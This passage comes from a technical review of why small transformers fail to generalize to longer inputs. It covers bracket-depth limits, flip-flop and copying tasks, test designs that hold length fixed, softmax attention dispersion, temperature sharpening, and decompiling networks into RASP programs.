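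Averaging runs with different constant slip rates gives a curve that falls more and more slowly on a logarithmic plot, because the accuracy of the least reliable runs nears zero first. Such a mixture therefore can't produce the accelerating fall that Hou and colleagues found. But a mixture of runs that are each perfect up to some length and then fail abruptly can reproduce any falling curve. If 90.5% of runs are still perfect at length 100, 60.6% at length 500, and so on, their average is exactly the curve for a slip rate of 0.001, although no run slips at random.

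Plotting every run separately removes this mixture, but each curve still averages over strings. Without random sampling, a trained network always gives the same answer to the same string, so its probability of error at length 500 is the share of strings of that length that it gets wrong. It may get different strings wrong for different reasons.

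## Which strings fail at a given length

A bracket counter capped at 20 accepts every balanced string of length 200 that nests at most 20 deep and wrongly rejects those that nest deeper. Its accuracy at that length therefore depends on which strings the experimenter picks. For example, it accepts an opening and closing pair repeated 100 times but rejects 100 opening brackets followed by 100 closing ones.

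Most tests use random strings, whose content changes as they get longer. Brackets nest deeper, short sequences recur more often, and a symbol can be farther from the one it depends on. Any of these changes could cause a drop in accuracy that looks like an effect of length.

### How deep random brackets go

The average maximum depth of a random balanced string with $n$ pairs of brackets is approximately

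$$\sqrt{\pi n} - \frac{3}{2}$$

Fulmek (2007), in *Asymptotics of the average height of 2-watermelons with a wall*, credits this result to a 1972 paper by de Bruijn, Knuth and Rice. A watermelon with a single path is a balanced string drawn as a line that goes up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one. The formula gives an average height of 16.2 for 100 pairs of brackets and 26.5 for 250.

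We can check the formula against exact totals. *Sum of heights of all 1-watermelons with wall of length 2n* (Finch, 2008) lists the sum of the maximum depths of all balanced strings of each length. For example, the five strings with three pairs have maximum depths of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, and the listed sum is 10. For strings with 27 pairs, the average maximum depth is 7.86 according to the listed sum and 7.71 according to the formula. The gap shrinks as strings get longer.

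Fulmek also gives the exact number of balanced strings that stay within depth $h$:

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\binom{2n}{n} - \sum_{k \ge 1}\left[\binom{2n}{n-k(h+2)-1} - 2\binom{2n}{n-k(h+2)} + \binom{2n}{n-k(h+2)+1}\right]$$

The first term is the number of all balanced strings. Setting $h = 20$ and dividing the whole expression by that number gives the share of them that the capped counter gets right.

| Length | Average depth (formula) | Accuracy of a counter capped at 20 (%) |
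|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.0 | 99.8 |
| 200 | 16.2 | 86 |
| 300 | 20.2 | 56 |
| 500 | 26.5 | 16 |

At each of these lengths, accuracy drops from 100% at depth 20 to 0% at depth 21. Plotting accuracy against length instead makes this look like a gradual loss of precision.

### Flip-flop strings of a single length

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) kept every training and test string at 512 symbols and changed only the content. The strings alternate instructions with bits. The instruction w stores the bit after it, i marks the next bit as irrelevant, and r must be followed by the most recently stored bit. After w 1 i 0 i 0 r, the correct next symbol is 1. The score counts only the bits predicted after r.

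In the training strings, 80% of the instructions are i, 10% are w, and 10% are r. The sparse test strings are 98% i, and the dense ones are 10% i.

| Strings | Average number of writes | Chance that the last write is over 100 instructions before the final read |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 26 | 1 in 38,000 |
| Sparse test | 3.5 | 37% |
| Dense test | 115 | Practically zero |

Transformers could appear perfect on new strings from the training distribution and still make occasional errors on both test sets. Their error rate varied a lot between random initializations and even within a single training run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth as many samples predicted every read correctly in all 100 runs.

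New position numbers can't explain these errors, because the length never changed. The transformers got most sparse strings right, as Liu and colleagues point out, but a model that used only the last few tokens would have to guess on many of them. Such a model would also do well on dense strings, where the last write is usually only two or three instructions back, so errors there need another cause, such as attending to the wrong write. Liu and colleagues show that in a simplified one-layer model, a head can put nearly all its attention on the wrong position unless its weights satisfy a precise condition.

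In a search for a remedy across 10,625 trained transformers, heavy dropout on the embeddings (randomly zeroing parts of the token vectors during training) and penalties for spread-out attention helped most on sparse strings, while fixed position vectors helped most on dense ones. Errors on sparse and dense strings therefore probably have different causes, although these changes affect training in many ways.

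Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked far better than anything else, and 6 of 25 such runs made no detected errors. This is a success for the architecture, but it doesn't show that those six networks learned an exact algorithm, because they may now fail on strings that are rare in the new mixture.

### Copying by looking up the previous symbols

In copying, whether symbols repeat matters more than a modest increase in length. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to copy strings in which no symbol occurred twice. Models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. When the strings contained only two different symbols, the models failed on longer ones. Huang and colleagues found the same difference in tests up to length 150.

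An induction head's lookup would produce this result. It works at any length if no symbol repeats, because the last copied symbol then has only one match in the original. In a random string of 50 a's and b's, about 25 places match the last symbol, and a and b follow them about equally often, so the lookup gives almost no information about which symbol comes next.

Matching more symbols makes the lookup more reliable. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, construct a two-layer transformer that matches the last $n$ symbols and copies correctly unless some sequence of $n$ symbols occurs twice. For a random string of length $L$ over $D$ symbols, they show that the probability of such a repeat is less than

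$$L^2 D^{-n}$$

They then trained transformers to copy random strings of up to 50 letters. The best model was almost perfect up to length 1,000. Its positional encoding, Hard-ALiBi, limits some attention heads to a few recent tokens and lets the others attend to all earlier tokens with no penalty for distance.

To find out how this model copied, they overwrote part of each test string with a sequence that already occurred elsewhere in it, which created a repeat without changing the length. Repeats of up to four letters made little difference, but accuracy fell when the repeat had five or more. The model's accuracy matched that of a program that looks up the last five letters.

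With 26 letters, about one in 11,000 random strings of length 50 contains a repeated five-letter sequence, and about 4% of those of length 1,000 do. A five-letter lookup should therefore copy at least 96% of random strings correctly at twenty times the training length, even though it is a heuristic. A four-letter lookup would also do well in training, where at most about 0.2% of strings contain a repeated four-letter sequence, but about two-thirds of strings of length 1,000 contain one.

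The same calculation explains why a two-symbol alphabet is much harder. Two symbols form only 32 different sequences of length five, so every string of 37 or more symbols must repeat one. To make accidental repeats as rare as they are for sequences of five letters, the model would have to match sequences of about 24 symbols.

### Shortcuts to an automaton's final state

An automaton needs 100 steps to read 100 symbols, but a six-layer transformer can't carry out 100 steps one after another. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how the transformer can still find the automaton's correct state. The paper defines a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the string.

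One kind of shortcut merges neighbouring symbols in pairs, as MLP-LDRU does. It treats each symbol as a function from states to states, so it works for every finite automaton. For the parity of 0110, the first round merges 01 and 10 into "switch" each, and the second merges these into "keep", so the number of 1s is even. Longer strings need more rounds, but a trained transformer has a fixed number of layers, so this shortcut stops working at some length.

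Other shortcuts need only a fixed number of layers. For parity, attention adds up the 1s and the feed-forward step checks whether the sum is odd. A theorem that Krohn and Rhodes published in 1965 shows that many other automata break down into counters of this kind and memory units like the flip-flop. Liu and colleagues show how to build each part with one layer.

These constructions are exact for any chosen length, so a shortcut is not necessarily a heuristic. Their weak point is the odd-or-even check, where ordinary feed-forward units in effect have to store an answer for every possible sum, so longer strings require more units. Units that compute a periodic function, such as a sine, would not need to store these answers. A transformer with ordinary units could learn the correct answers for the sums in its training data but have no answers for other sums.

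The experiments fit this account. Transformers trained on strings of length 100 reached over 99% accuracy on new strings for every finite automaton tested, counting the best of 20 runs. On parity, their accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from the 50% used in training, and they struggled with counts of 1s that were rare in training. Only about one in 30,000 random strings of length 100 has fewer than 30 1s or more than 70. The LSTM's accuracy remained perfect as the share of 1s changed.

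Training with randomly shifted positions improved the transformers' accuracy on longer strings but did not make it perfect. We would expect this if both unfamiliar positions and unfamiliar sums cause errors. Liu and colleagues present the table of sums as a possible explanation because they did not work out the full mechanism of these networks.

### Building tests with length held fixed

Random addition problems rarely contain long carry chains, so a random test can miss failures on them. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. Fewer than one random 50-digit sum in 200 million has ten such columns in a row. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested sums of the same length with the longest possible carry chain, such as 381 + 619. They gave the models markers for lining up the digits. Models that wrote the answer from left to right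 generalized to longer random sums but not at all to those with long carries. Models that wrote the last digit first generalized to both, because each new digit needs only the carry from the column just before it. When the training data included carry chains of all lengths, the left-to-right models generalized to long carries too.

The same approach works for other tasks:

1. Fix the length. Start inside the training range, then repeat the test at a longer length.
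2. For each suspected mechanism, work out which property of a string should make it fail, and at what value.
3. Build strings just below and just above that value. Keep the correct answer, the number of each symbol and the position of the question the same where possible.
4. Include strings with the opposite answer, made by a small edit, so that a network can't pass by always giving the same answer.
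5. Keep the property fixed and vary the length. If accuracy still falls, the property doesn't fully explain the failure.

For a counter capped at 20, one test string could have 20 opening brackets, 20 closing ones and then 80 separate pairs. The other could have 21 of each and then 79 pairs. Both are balanced and have 200 symbols, but the counter accepts only the first. The longest distance between two matching brackets also rises, from 39 to 41. A third string, with one pair of brackets around 99 separate pairs, can test distance separately, because its outer brackets are 199 places apart but its depth is only 2.

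Hand-made strings like these are very regular, so it is worth adding random ones with a chosen depth limit. Prodinger (2026), in *The height of Dyck paths and checkerboard labellings*, gives a recursion for counting them:

$$H_i = \frac{1}{1 - zH_{i-1}}, \qquad H_0 = 1$$

The coefficient of $z^n$ in $H_i$ is the number of balanced strings with $n$ pairs and depth at most $i$. The recursion holds because any such string is a sequence of blocks, each consisting of a pair of brackets around a string of depth at most $i-1$. A program can use the counts to choose block sizes so that every string within the depth limit is equally likely.

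The table gives a contrast for each mechanism. In every row, the length stays the same.

| Task | What to vary | Mechanism it tests | Expected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Depth, from 20 to 21 | Counter capped at 20 | From depth 21 |
| Brackets | Distance between partners, at depth 2 or less | Search over a limited distance | Beyond that distance |
| Flip-flop | Distance to the last write, with the number of writes fixed | Use of recent tokens only | When the write is too far back |
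| Flip-flop | Number of earlier writes, with the last write fixed | Attention to the wrong write | More often with more writes |
| Copying | Length of one repeated sequence | Lookup of the last $n$ symbols | From a repeat of $n$ symbols |
| Parity | Number of 1s | Table of sums | At sums rare in training |
| Addition | Length of the carry chain | Use of nearby digits only | When the chain is too long |

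The order of the input can also distinguish mechanisms. Jelassi and colleagues gave models a string and a short sequence from it, the key, and asked what followed the key in the string. When the key came after the string, the models had to remember the whole string. Transformers trained on up to 30 tokens did well up to length 100, while LSTMs and Mamba, whose memory is fixed, did poorly beyond the training lengths. The LSTMs and Mamba generalized perfectly when the key came first, since they only had to remember the key and watch for it. Their failure with the key last therefore points to limited memory rather than a general difficulty with longer inputs.

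Adding writes at random to a flip-flop string also brings the last write closer to the final read, so either could explain a change in accuracy. The experimenter can avoid this by keeping the last write ten instructions before the final read, with only i instructions in between, and adding all the extra writes earlier. If half of the extra writes store the wrong bit, however many there are, the number of misleading writes grows while their share stays the same.

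## Attention weights as inputs grow

The weights in an attention head add up to one, so every token added to a string takes weight from the others. On long inputs the weights often become nearly equal, which researchers call attention dispersion. Dispersion could explain why a transformer that has learned the right rule still makes mistakes on long strings. But some heads have nearly equal weights because their rule requires it, and a network with such weights may be failing for another reason.

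### Heads that average and heads that select

An averaging head gives each token in an input of length $n$ a weight of $1/n$. If one token's value changes from $v$ to $v'$, the head's output changes by $(v'-v)/n$. The exact algorithm in the bracket counter uses such a head to compute the nesting depth divided by the length, and later layers only have to determine whether the result is negative, zero or positive. Any difficulty arises when a later layer has to detect a difference of $1/n$.

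The outputs of an averaging head also vary less across random strings as the strings get longer, because the standard deviation of an average of $n$ independent values is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, measured roughly this rate in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on random tokens without positional encoding. The variation still fell clearly with ordinary sentences and positional encoding. On long strings, the layers after such a head therefore receive inputs that they rarely saw in training.

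A sharp head, by contrast, should give nearly all its weight to the latest write when answering a read in a flip-flop string, however many other tokens there are. If its weights flatten, it no longer follows that rule.

### Why the largest weight must fall

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that a head cannot stay sharp forever if its scores stay within a fixed range. Suppose every score lies between $m$ and $M$, and call the difference $\delta = M - m$ the spread. In the softmax formula for the weight of token $k$, the numerator is at most $e^M$, and each of the $n$ terms in the sum is at least $e^m$, so

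$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} \le \frac{e^M}{n\,e^m} = \frac{e^\delta}{n}$$

By the same argument with the bounds swapped, every weight is at least $e^{-\delta}/n$. With a fixed spread, all the weights, including the largest, therefore shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

They also show that the spread has a fixed limit in any transformer that builds its input vectors from a finite list. Those vectors all lie in a bounded region. A feed-forward step is continuous, so it maps this region to another bounded one. An attention step takes weighted averages, which cannot lie outside the range of the values averaged. Queries, keys and their dot products therefore stay within fixed bounds at every layer, however long the string is.

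Positional encodings can break these assumptions. ALiBi's penalty grows without limit as distance increases, so the spread of its scores has no fixed bound. With a slope of 1/2 and otherwise equal scores, the current token gets about 39% of the weight at any length. The theorem also does not apply if the model multiplies its scores by the logarithm of the input length, as in the theory of Huang and colleagues.

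### How much weight a real head can keep

The spread determines when dispersion starts to matter. Veličković and colleagues measured it in the heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 and averaged 5.69. For a given spread, the largest possible weight occurs when one token has the highest score and all the others share the lowest:

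$$\alpha_{\max} = \frac{e^\delta}{e^\delta + n - 1}$$

| Spread $\delta$ | Largest weight, 16 tokens (%) | 256 tokens (%) | 4,096 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.28 (lowest in Gemma 2B) | 39 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| 5.69 (average) | 95 | 54 | 7 |
| 14.78 (highest) | over 99.9 | over 99.9 | 99.8 |

The theorem applies to all three rows, but at 4,096 tokens it makes no practical difference to a head with the highest spread. These figures are upper limits on the top token's weight, which is lower in most heads because many scores lie between the two extremes.

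Keeping 95% of the weight on one token requires a spread between the highest and lowest attention logits of at least 5.7 at 16 tokens, 8.5 at 256 and 11.3 at 4,096. Each doubling of the length adds about 0.7. Training on short strings does little to widen the spread beyond what those strings need. Veličković and colleagues suggest that the training signal for widening it may vanish once the weights are sharp. They also prove that a wide spread requires query and key matrices with large norms, unless the input vectors have large norms.

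Two things can reduce the top token's weight on a longer string: more competitors or a smaller lead in score. If $w$ is its weight, then

$$\log\frac{w}{1-w} = \Delta - \log(n-1)$$

where $\Delta$ is its score minus the logarithm of the average of $e^{s}$ over the other tokens. If $\Delta$ is the same at lengths 50 and 500, the number of competitors accounts for the whole loss of weight. If $\Delta$ falls, the scores have changed too, perhaps because of unfamiliar positions. *SharpDraft* (2026) makes a similar separation for a group of top-scoring tokens during long text generation.

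### A small weight can still decide the answer

Chiang and Cholak built two transformers that decide whether the first symbol of a string is a 1. Both have an attention head that scores the first position higher than the others by a fixed amount $c$, so the attention weight on that position falls as $1/n$ with string length $n$.

In one of them, the other tokens contribute nothing to the output. As in their exact parity network, the answer is right at every length, but confidence falls as the signal from the first symbol shrinks. In the other, every 1 pushes the output up and every 0 pushes it down, and the first symbol has $e^c$ times the weight of each other token. The answer for a 1 followed only by 0s is therefore wrong once there are more than $e^c$ other tokens.

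Random strings rarely expose this failure because most of the other votes cancel. With $c = 5.69$, the first symbol has about 296 votes. A solid block of 0s outvotes it at a length of around 300, but the net vote of 4,096 random tokens is typically only about 64 in either direction. At length 4,096, the network would still get almost every random string right, even though the first symbol has at most 7% of the weight.

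Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers on this task with strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 symbols and tested them on strings of 1,000. None was perfect, and those trained on length 10 did hardly better than guessing. The shorter the training strings, the less weight the first position received. In the voting model, a head with just over ten votes, the minimum for strings of 10 symbols, would get about 62% of random 1,000-symbol strings right, which fits these results reasonably well.

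### Finding the largest of many items

Veličković and colleagues tested dispersion on the max retrieval task. Each item in a set has a random priority between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of ten classes, and the model must output the class of the item with the highest priority. The model has a single attention head between small feed-forward networks. It has no positional encoding, and the order of the items is irrelevant, so unfamiliar positions cannot cause errors.

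The model was trained on sets of 5 to 16 items. Its accuracy, averaged over ten runs, was 98.6% at 16 items, 81.3% at 256 and 12.4% at 16,384, where guessing gives 10%. On small sets the attention head put nearly all its weight on the correct item, but on larger sets the weights became more equal.

This looks like the effect the theorem describes, but the task also gets harder as sets grow because the two highest priorities get closer together. The average gap between them is $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.059 for 16 items and 0.00024 for 4,096. Suppose the score rises linearly with priority, by 100 from the lowest priority to the highest. The other items' combined weight is then, on average, about 0.15 times the top item's weight with 16 items and about 41 times with 4,096. If the other items all had the lowest score, a spread of 100 would make dispersion negligible even with 4,096 items.

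How much a head must sharpen its attention therefore depends on how the competing scores are distributed. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, prove this in general by counting how many scores lie within each distance of the top one. Their result explains why earlier analyses disagreed, recommending multipliers from $\sqrt{\log n}$ to $(\log n)^2$. For the straight-line score in max retrieval, the gap between the top two scores shrinks as $1/n$, so the multiplier has to grow in proportion to $n$, and even $(\log n)^2$ would eventually be too small.

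### Sharpening a network after training

Sharpening a trained network's attention weights directly tests whether dispersion causes its errors. The usual method is to divide all the attention scores by a temperature $\theta$ below 1 before the softmax, which widens the gaps between scores without changing their ranking. If the network then answers correctly, the ranking was probably already right, and the softmax had spread the attention too evenly. If the errors remain, the wrong token may have the top score, or the fault may lie elsewhere in the network.

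Veličković and colleagues use an adaptive temperature, which they set from the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how spread out the weights are. They collected inputs on which the correct item did not have the highest score, found the temperature that gave the correct item the most weight on each input, and fitted a formula to the results. The formula lowers the temperature only moderately, because a very low temperature would put all the weight on the wrong item on these inputs.

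This raised accuracy at 1,024 items from 53.8% to 57.7% without retraining. The gain is statistically reliable but restores less than a tenth of the accuracy lost between 16 and 1,024 items. The table compares this result with those of Li and colleagues, who ran the same kind of test with 100 training runs. It also includes results for networks they trained separately with layer normalization directly after the attention head.

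| Network and source | 16 items | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (Veličković and colleagues) | 98.6 | 81.3 | 53.8 | 22.6 | 12.4 |
| Same weights, adaptive temperature | 98.6 | 82.1 | 57.7 | 24.9 | 14.0 |
| Softmax (Li and colleagues) | 99.6 | 93.7 | 78.0 | 44.2 | 20.8 |
| Same method, adaptive temperature | 99.6 | 94.1 | 81.2 | 54.2 | 27.1 |
| Normalization after attention | 99.6 | 94.8 | 81.0 | 49.2 | 22.6 |
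| Normalization and adaptive temperature | 99.7 | 95.1 | 84.0 | 58.9 | 30.4 |

At 4,096 items, adaptive temperature adds 10 points in one study and 2.3 in the other. The softmax baselines also differ by more than 20 points at that size, so training details clearly affect the results, and no single figure can represent how much dispersion hurts performance on this task.

On a second task, dictionary lookup, Li and colleagues found that adaptive temperature raised accuracy at 1,024 items only from 67.6% to 67.8%, while normalization raised it to 71.7%. Either the blurring of the weights was not the main problem on this task, or this temperature formula did not suit it.

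### Separating dispersion from errors in the scores

A moderate temperature leaves some dispersion in the attention weights, so a weak recovery in accuracy is hard to interpret. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, evaluates trained networks at zero temperature, where only the top-scoring candidates count, including ties. This removes dispersion completely, so any remaining errors must have another cause.

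One of the test tasks uses the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if each attribute, such as colour or shape, is the same on all three or different on all three. The network has to detect whether any two cards on the table complete a set with a card in hand, so its attention weights are spread over pairs of cards. With scores set by hand, a temperature tuned for 8 cards failed from 48 cards on, and one tuned for 32 failed from 256. Sharpening attention in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pairs worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards. A logarithm is enough here because the best wrong pair scores a fixed amount below a correct one, however many cards are on the table.

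Networks trained on 8 cards gave the right answer on 72.0% of deals with 364 cards. Multiplying their attention scores by 2, 4 and 8, without retraining, raised this to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%, and setting the temperature to zero gave 99.8%. Networks with the wrong ranking would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

Max retrieval gave a different result. Mohsenvand trained softmax networks on the original task. On inputs of 4,096 items, the networks were 17.6% accurate with the ordinary softmax and 36.3% accurate with the temperature set to zero. About three-quarters of the errors remained at zero temperature, so dispersion caused only some of them.

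The rest came from the scores. Within each class, the score rose with priority as it should, but each class also had its own small offset. Across 20 trained networks, these offsets ranged from 1.9 to 6.0 thousandths of the priority range. With 16 items, the average gap between the top two priorities is about ten times the largest offset, so the offsets rarely change the network's choice during training. With 4,096 items, even the smallest offset is about eight times the average gap, and the network often picks an item because its class has a larger offset. The offsets alone predicted each network's accuracy at zero temperature to within 0.5 percentage points.

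These networks did worse than the published ones, by up to 18.5 points at some sizes, and the published networks may have had smaller offsets. But the close prediction is strong evidence for the explanation in the networks Mohsenvand examined.

This fault could be called a heuristic, because "rank by priority plus a small class bonus" is a specific wrong rule that works well enough on small sets. It could equally be the right rule applied with limited resolution. Formal languages have no random priorities, but a similar problem can arise when a head has to find the latest write by comparing positions. In a NoPE model, for example, neighbouring positions get harder to tell apart as strings grow.

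A third network had the right rule. It compared priorities directly, counted how many other items outranked each item, and picked the item with a count of zero. In training and in ordinary use the count was soft, meaning a comparison could add a fraction instead of exactly 0 or 1, and accuracy at 4,096 items was 42%. At zero temperature, which removes the fractions, the same weights gave the right answer on at least 99.96% of sets at every size up to 16,384, in every run. Presumably the fractions were too small to matter with 15 other items but added up with thousands.

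| Network | Ordinary reading (%) | Zero temperature (%) | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| SET, 364 cards | 72.0 | 99.8 | Dispersion |
| Max retrieval with softmax, 4,096 items | 17.6 | 36.3 | Dispersion and class offsets |
| Max retrieval with a soft count, 4,096 items | 42 | at least 99.96 | Blurred comparisons |

From their ordinary accuracy curves, one could easily give the two max-retrieval networks the same diagnosis.

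Mohsenvand describes another fault in networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and carry numbers from one pass to the next. On depth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, the correct answer's lead was about 15 near the depths seen in training but fell to between −0.6 and 4.4 deeper in the search. When the lead is negative, the network chooses a wrong answer, and sharpening the final choice cannot correct it.

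### Sharp attention to the wrong token

In their flip-flop study, Liu and colleagues penalized spread-out attention weights during training to prevent dispersion. The weights became sharp and errors fell by about a factor of ten, but some errors remained. In one small model, a head attended to a write near the start of the string instead of the latest one. In others, the head attended to the correct write at early positions in a long string, but attended sharply to wrong ones at later positions.

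These heads show no dispersion when they fail, and a lower temperature would only concentrate their attention further. Comparing the top two scores helps to detect such faults. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) defines the discrepancy of a head as the largest difference between its top two scores on inputs of a given length. If the discrepancy is zero, no temperature can single out the correct token. A large discrepancy shows only that the head clearly favors one token on some input, so the experimenter still has to check whether that token is correct.

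A failure to recover can also mislead in a network with many heads. Multiplying every score by three improves the sharp heads but may harm the averaging heads. Two tokens whose scores differ by 0.5 have weights in a ratio of 1.6 to 1. Tripling the scores raises the ratio to 4.5 to 1, and the head no longer computes the proportion that the next layer was trained to use. *AdaRoPE* (2026) also argues that different heads need different scaling as inputs grow. Sharpening one head at a time avoids this problem and shows which heads matter.

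### Networks trained with other kinds of attention

Many proposed remedies change the attention rule before training. As with randomized positions, their success is weaker evidence about an existing network, because a network trained with the changed rule may have learned a different method.

Chiang and Cholak multiplied all attention scores by $\log n$ in training and testing. In their voting network with $c = 1$, this gives the first symbol $n$ votes against $n-1$, so it always wins. The trained networks also became perfect at length 1,000, regardless of training length. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, the same change raised a standard quality score from 11.4 to 12.4 when models were trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. It made no significant difference when training and test sentences had the same range of lengths.

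Other researchers replace softmax with a function that can give a token exactly zero weight. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, use one called entmax. In the version they tested, the weight of token $i$ is

$$\alpha_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{s_i}{2} - \tau\right)^2$$

with $\tau$ set so that the weights add up to one. If one token scores 2 and all the others score 0, then $\tau = 0$ and that token gets all the weight, whether it has ten competitors or a million. Under softmax, its weight would keep falling as competitors were added. Entmax doesn't prevent dispersion in every case, since its weights also spread out if the number of tokens near the top score keeps growing. It can also ignore too much when many tokens are relevant. The full method, ASEntmax, therefore learns for each head how to rescale the scores with length.

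Small transformers were trained on inputs of 64 tokens, and an answer counted as correct only if all of it was right. In associative recall, the model has to find the values stored with given keys.

| Task | Test length, relative to training | Softmax | Softmax scaled by $\log n$ | Entmax | ASEntmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associative recall | 256 times | 80.2 | 90.6 | 66.8 | 99.0 |
| Associative recall | 1,024 times | 3.0 | 26.7 | 9.3 | 95.3 |
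| Reversal | 4 times | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.5 | 96.4 |
| Sorting | 2 times | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Sorting | 8 times | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Dispersion is a plausible cause of the softmax model's failure on associative recall, because accuracy holds up over a huge range of lengths before it falls, and scaling by $\log n$ delays the fall. Dispersion explains the sorting result less well. If the competitors have the same mix of scores as before, doubling the length only halves the odds in favour of the top token, so a weight of 99% becomes about 98%. That change cannot take a comfortably sharp model from 100% accuracy to zero, and scaling by $\log n$ didn't help. Either the softmax model was only just sharp enough at 64 tokens, or it learned a method that depends on the training length. In the second case, the sparse model must have learned a different method, because it succeeded.

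The theorem also does not apply if the softmax normalization is removed, because the weights no longer have to share a fixed total. But *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) reports a selection task on which removing it lowered accuracy on longer inputs. A network with unnormalized linear attention scored 96% at training lengths but 7% at length 48, where guessing gives 5% and the softmax network scored 100%. The linear network had fitted the short inputs in a way that did not depend on finding the target token.

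### Rescaling after an averaging head

Normalization after attention suits averaging heads because it can undo a uniform shrinkage of their output. In *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026) study a task in which the model reads a list of different tokens and must give equal probability to every token not in the list. One averaging head is enough to do this, with each token in the list lowering its own output score, but the average dilutes this effect as the list grows.

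They prove that if such a model separates absent tokens from present ones by more than $C$ at lengths one and two, and meets a balance condition, it separates them by more than $2C/s$ at every length $s$ from three up to one less than the vocabulary size. The model has the right rule at all these lengths but implements it imprecisely. The bound limits how fast the separation can shrink, but by length eight it guarantees only a quarter of $C$.

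Rescaling the output to a standard size should restore the separation, and in the experiments, models with normalization after attention did generalize better. The benefit was less consistent on formal languages. Models that normalized both before and after attention did better on brackets nested at most ten deep. After training on strings up to length 100, they also did better at lengths up to 460 on the language of binary strings in which no odd run of 1s is followed by an odd run of 0s. Normalization made little difference on another regular language.

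Rescaling multiplies the whole output by one factor, so it can't recover a signal that other tokens have outweighed. In Chiang and Cholak's voting network, it would increase the network's confidence in a wrong answer. A network that improves with normalization therefore probably had a correct output that was too small for the next layer, or too different in scale from what that layer received in training.

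### When flat weights identify an averaging head

Veličković and colleagues also asked Gemma 2B to find the maximum in lists of numbers, and plotted the entropy of every attention head in the first block. The entropy rose as the lists grew, which confirms that dispersion occurs in a working language model, but they did not test which of those heads affect the answer. A head that handles punctuation, for example, could spread its attention more widely without affecting how the model finds the maximum.

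A head's attention entropy can rise as inputs grow even if the head hasn't lost its target. For example, if a head always puts 95% of its weight on one token and divides the rest evenly, its entropy rises from 0.33 at 16 tokens to 0.61 at 4,096. Vasylenko and colleagues divide entropy by its maximum, $\log n$, because that also rises with the number of tokens $n$. For this head, the ratio falls from 0.12 to 0.07. When the experimenter knows which token the task requires, the weight on that token is a more direct measure.

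Attention weights at training lengths help distinguish an averaging head, whose weights are already flat there, from a sharp head that disperses, whose weights are flat only on longer inputs. The scores in an averaging head should also be nearly equal, except for any tokens it is meant to leave out. These checks describe only what one head does. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves that transformers can generalize well on bracket languages without any attention pattern that reflects how the brackets match. A recognizable pattern also doesn't prove that the model uses it, because later layers may ignore it.

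Low weights are easier to interpret than high ones. As Liu and colleagues point out, a weight near zero means that the head takes almost nothing directly from that token. A high weight shows only that the head could take something from it. Sharp heads are therefore more informative, because their many low weights rule out most of the string as a direct source.

Replacing a head's attention weights would test the averaging explanation directly. The experimenter runs the trained network with equal weights in that head, then with all the weight on the head's top token. If only the equal weights leave the answers unchanged, the network uses the head to average. If only the single token does, the network uses the head to select. If neither replacement changes the answers, the head's entropy does not affect the network's errors, unless another head can do the same job. Replacing the weights in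 several heads at once would check for such a backup.

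## Programs extracted from trained transformers

Decompilation aims to rewrite a whole trained transformer as a short, readable program that gives the same answers, whereas attention weights describe only what one head does. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) applies it to small transformers trained on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and on the 17 regular languages from Huang and colleagues (2024). The set-up is much the same as in the 2024 study, with learned absolute positional encodings, random offsets, training on lengths up to 50 and tests up to 150.

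### From weights to a short program

The method starts by rewriting the weights as a program. With absolute positional encoding, each attention score in the first layer is a sum of four terms that pair tokens and positions, and each term becomes one line of the program. The matrices in these lines are readable because they have a row or column for every symbol or position, whereas the entries of a transformer's own vectors usually have no individual meaning.

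Later layers work on the sum of everything before them, so the number of pairings grows very fast. For finding the most frequent letter in a string, a model with one layer of four heads becomes a 56-line program, while a model with four such layers becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

This translation is exact only if layer normalization is linear, but normalization divides each vector by a measure of its spread, so the parts of the vector can't be treated separately. The method replaces the divisor with a constant and checks whether the model still gives nearly the same answers.

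The next step removes parts of the model that can be cut without changing its answers. Each connection gets a trainable gate, and closing the gate replaces the connection's signal with a constant. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the output close to the original model's. The researchers prune large groups of lines first, so they never have to write out all 16 million. Both models for the most-frequent-letter task shrink to the same three lines, which average the tokens read so far and output the letter with the largest share.

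The method then tries to replace the remaining matrices and feed-forward steps with operations from a small library, such as "the symbols match" or "one position back". In the published programs, this worked for about a third of the matrices and 19% of the feed-forward steps. If nothing in the library fits, a person has to work out what the operation does from its entries or from sample inputs and outputs.

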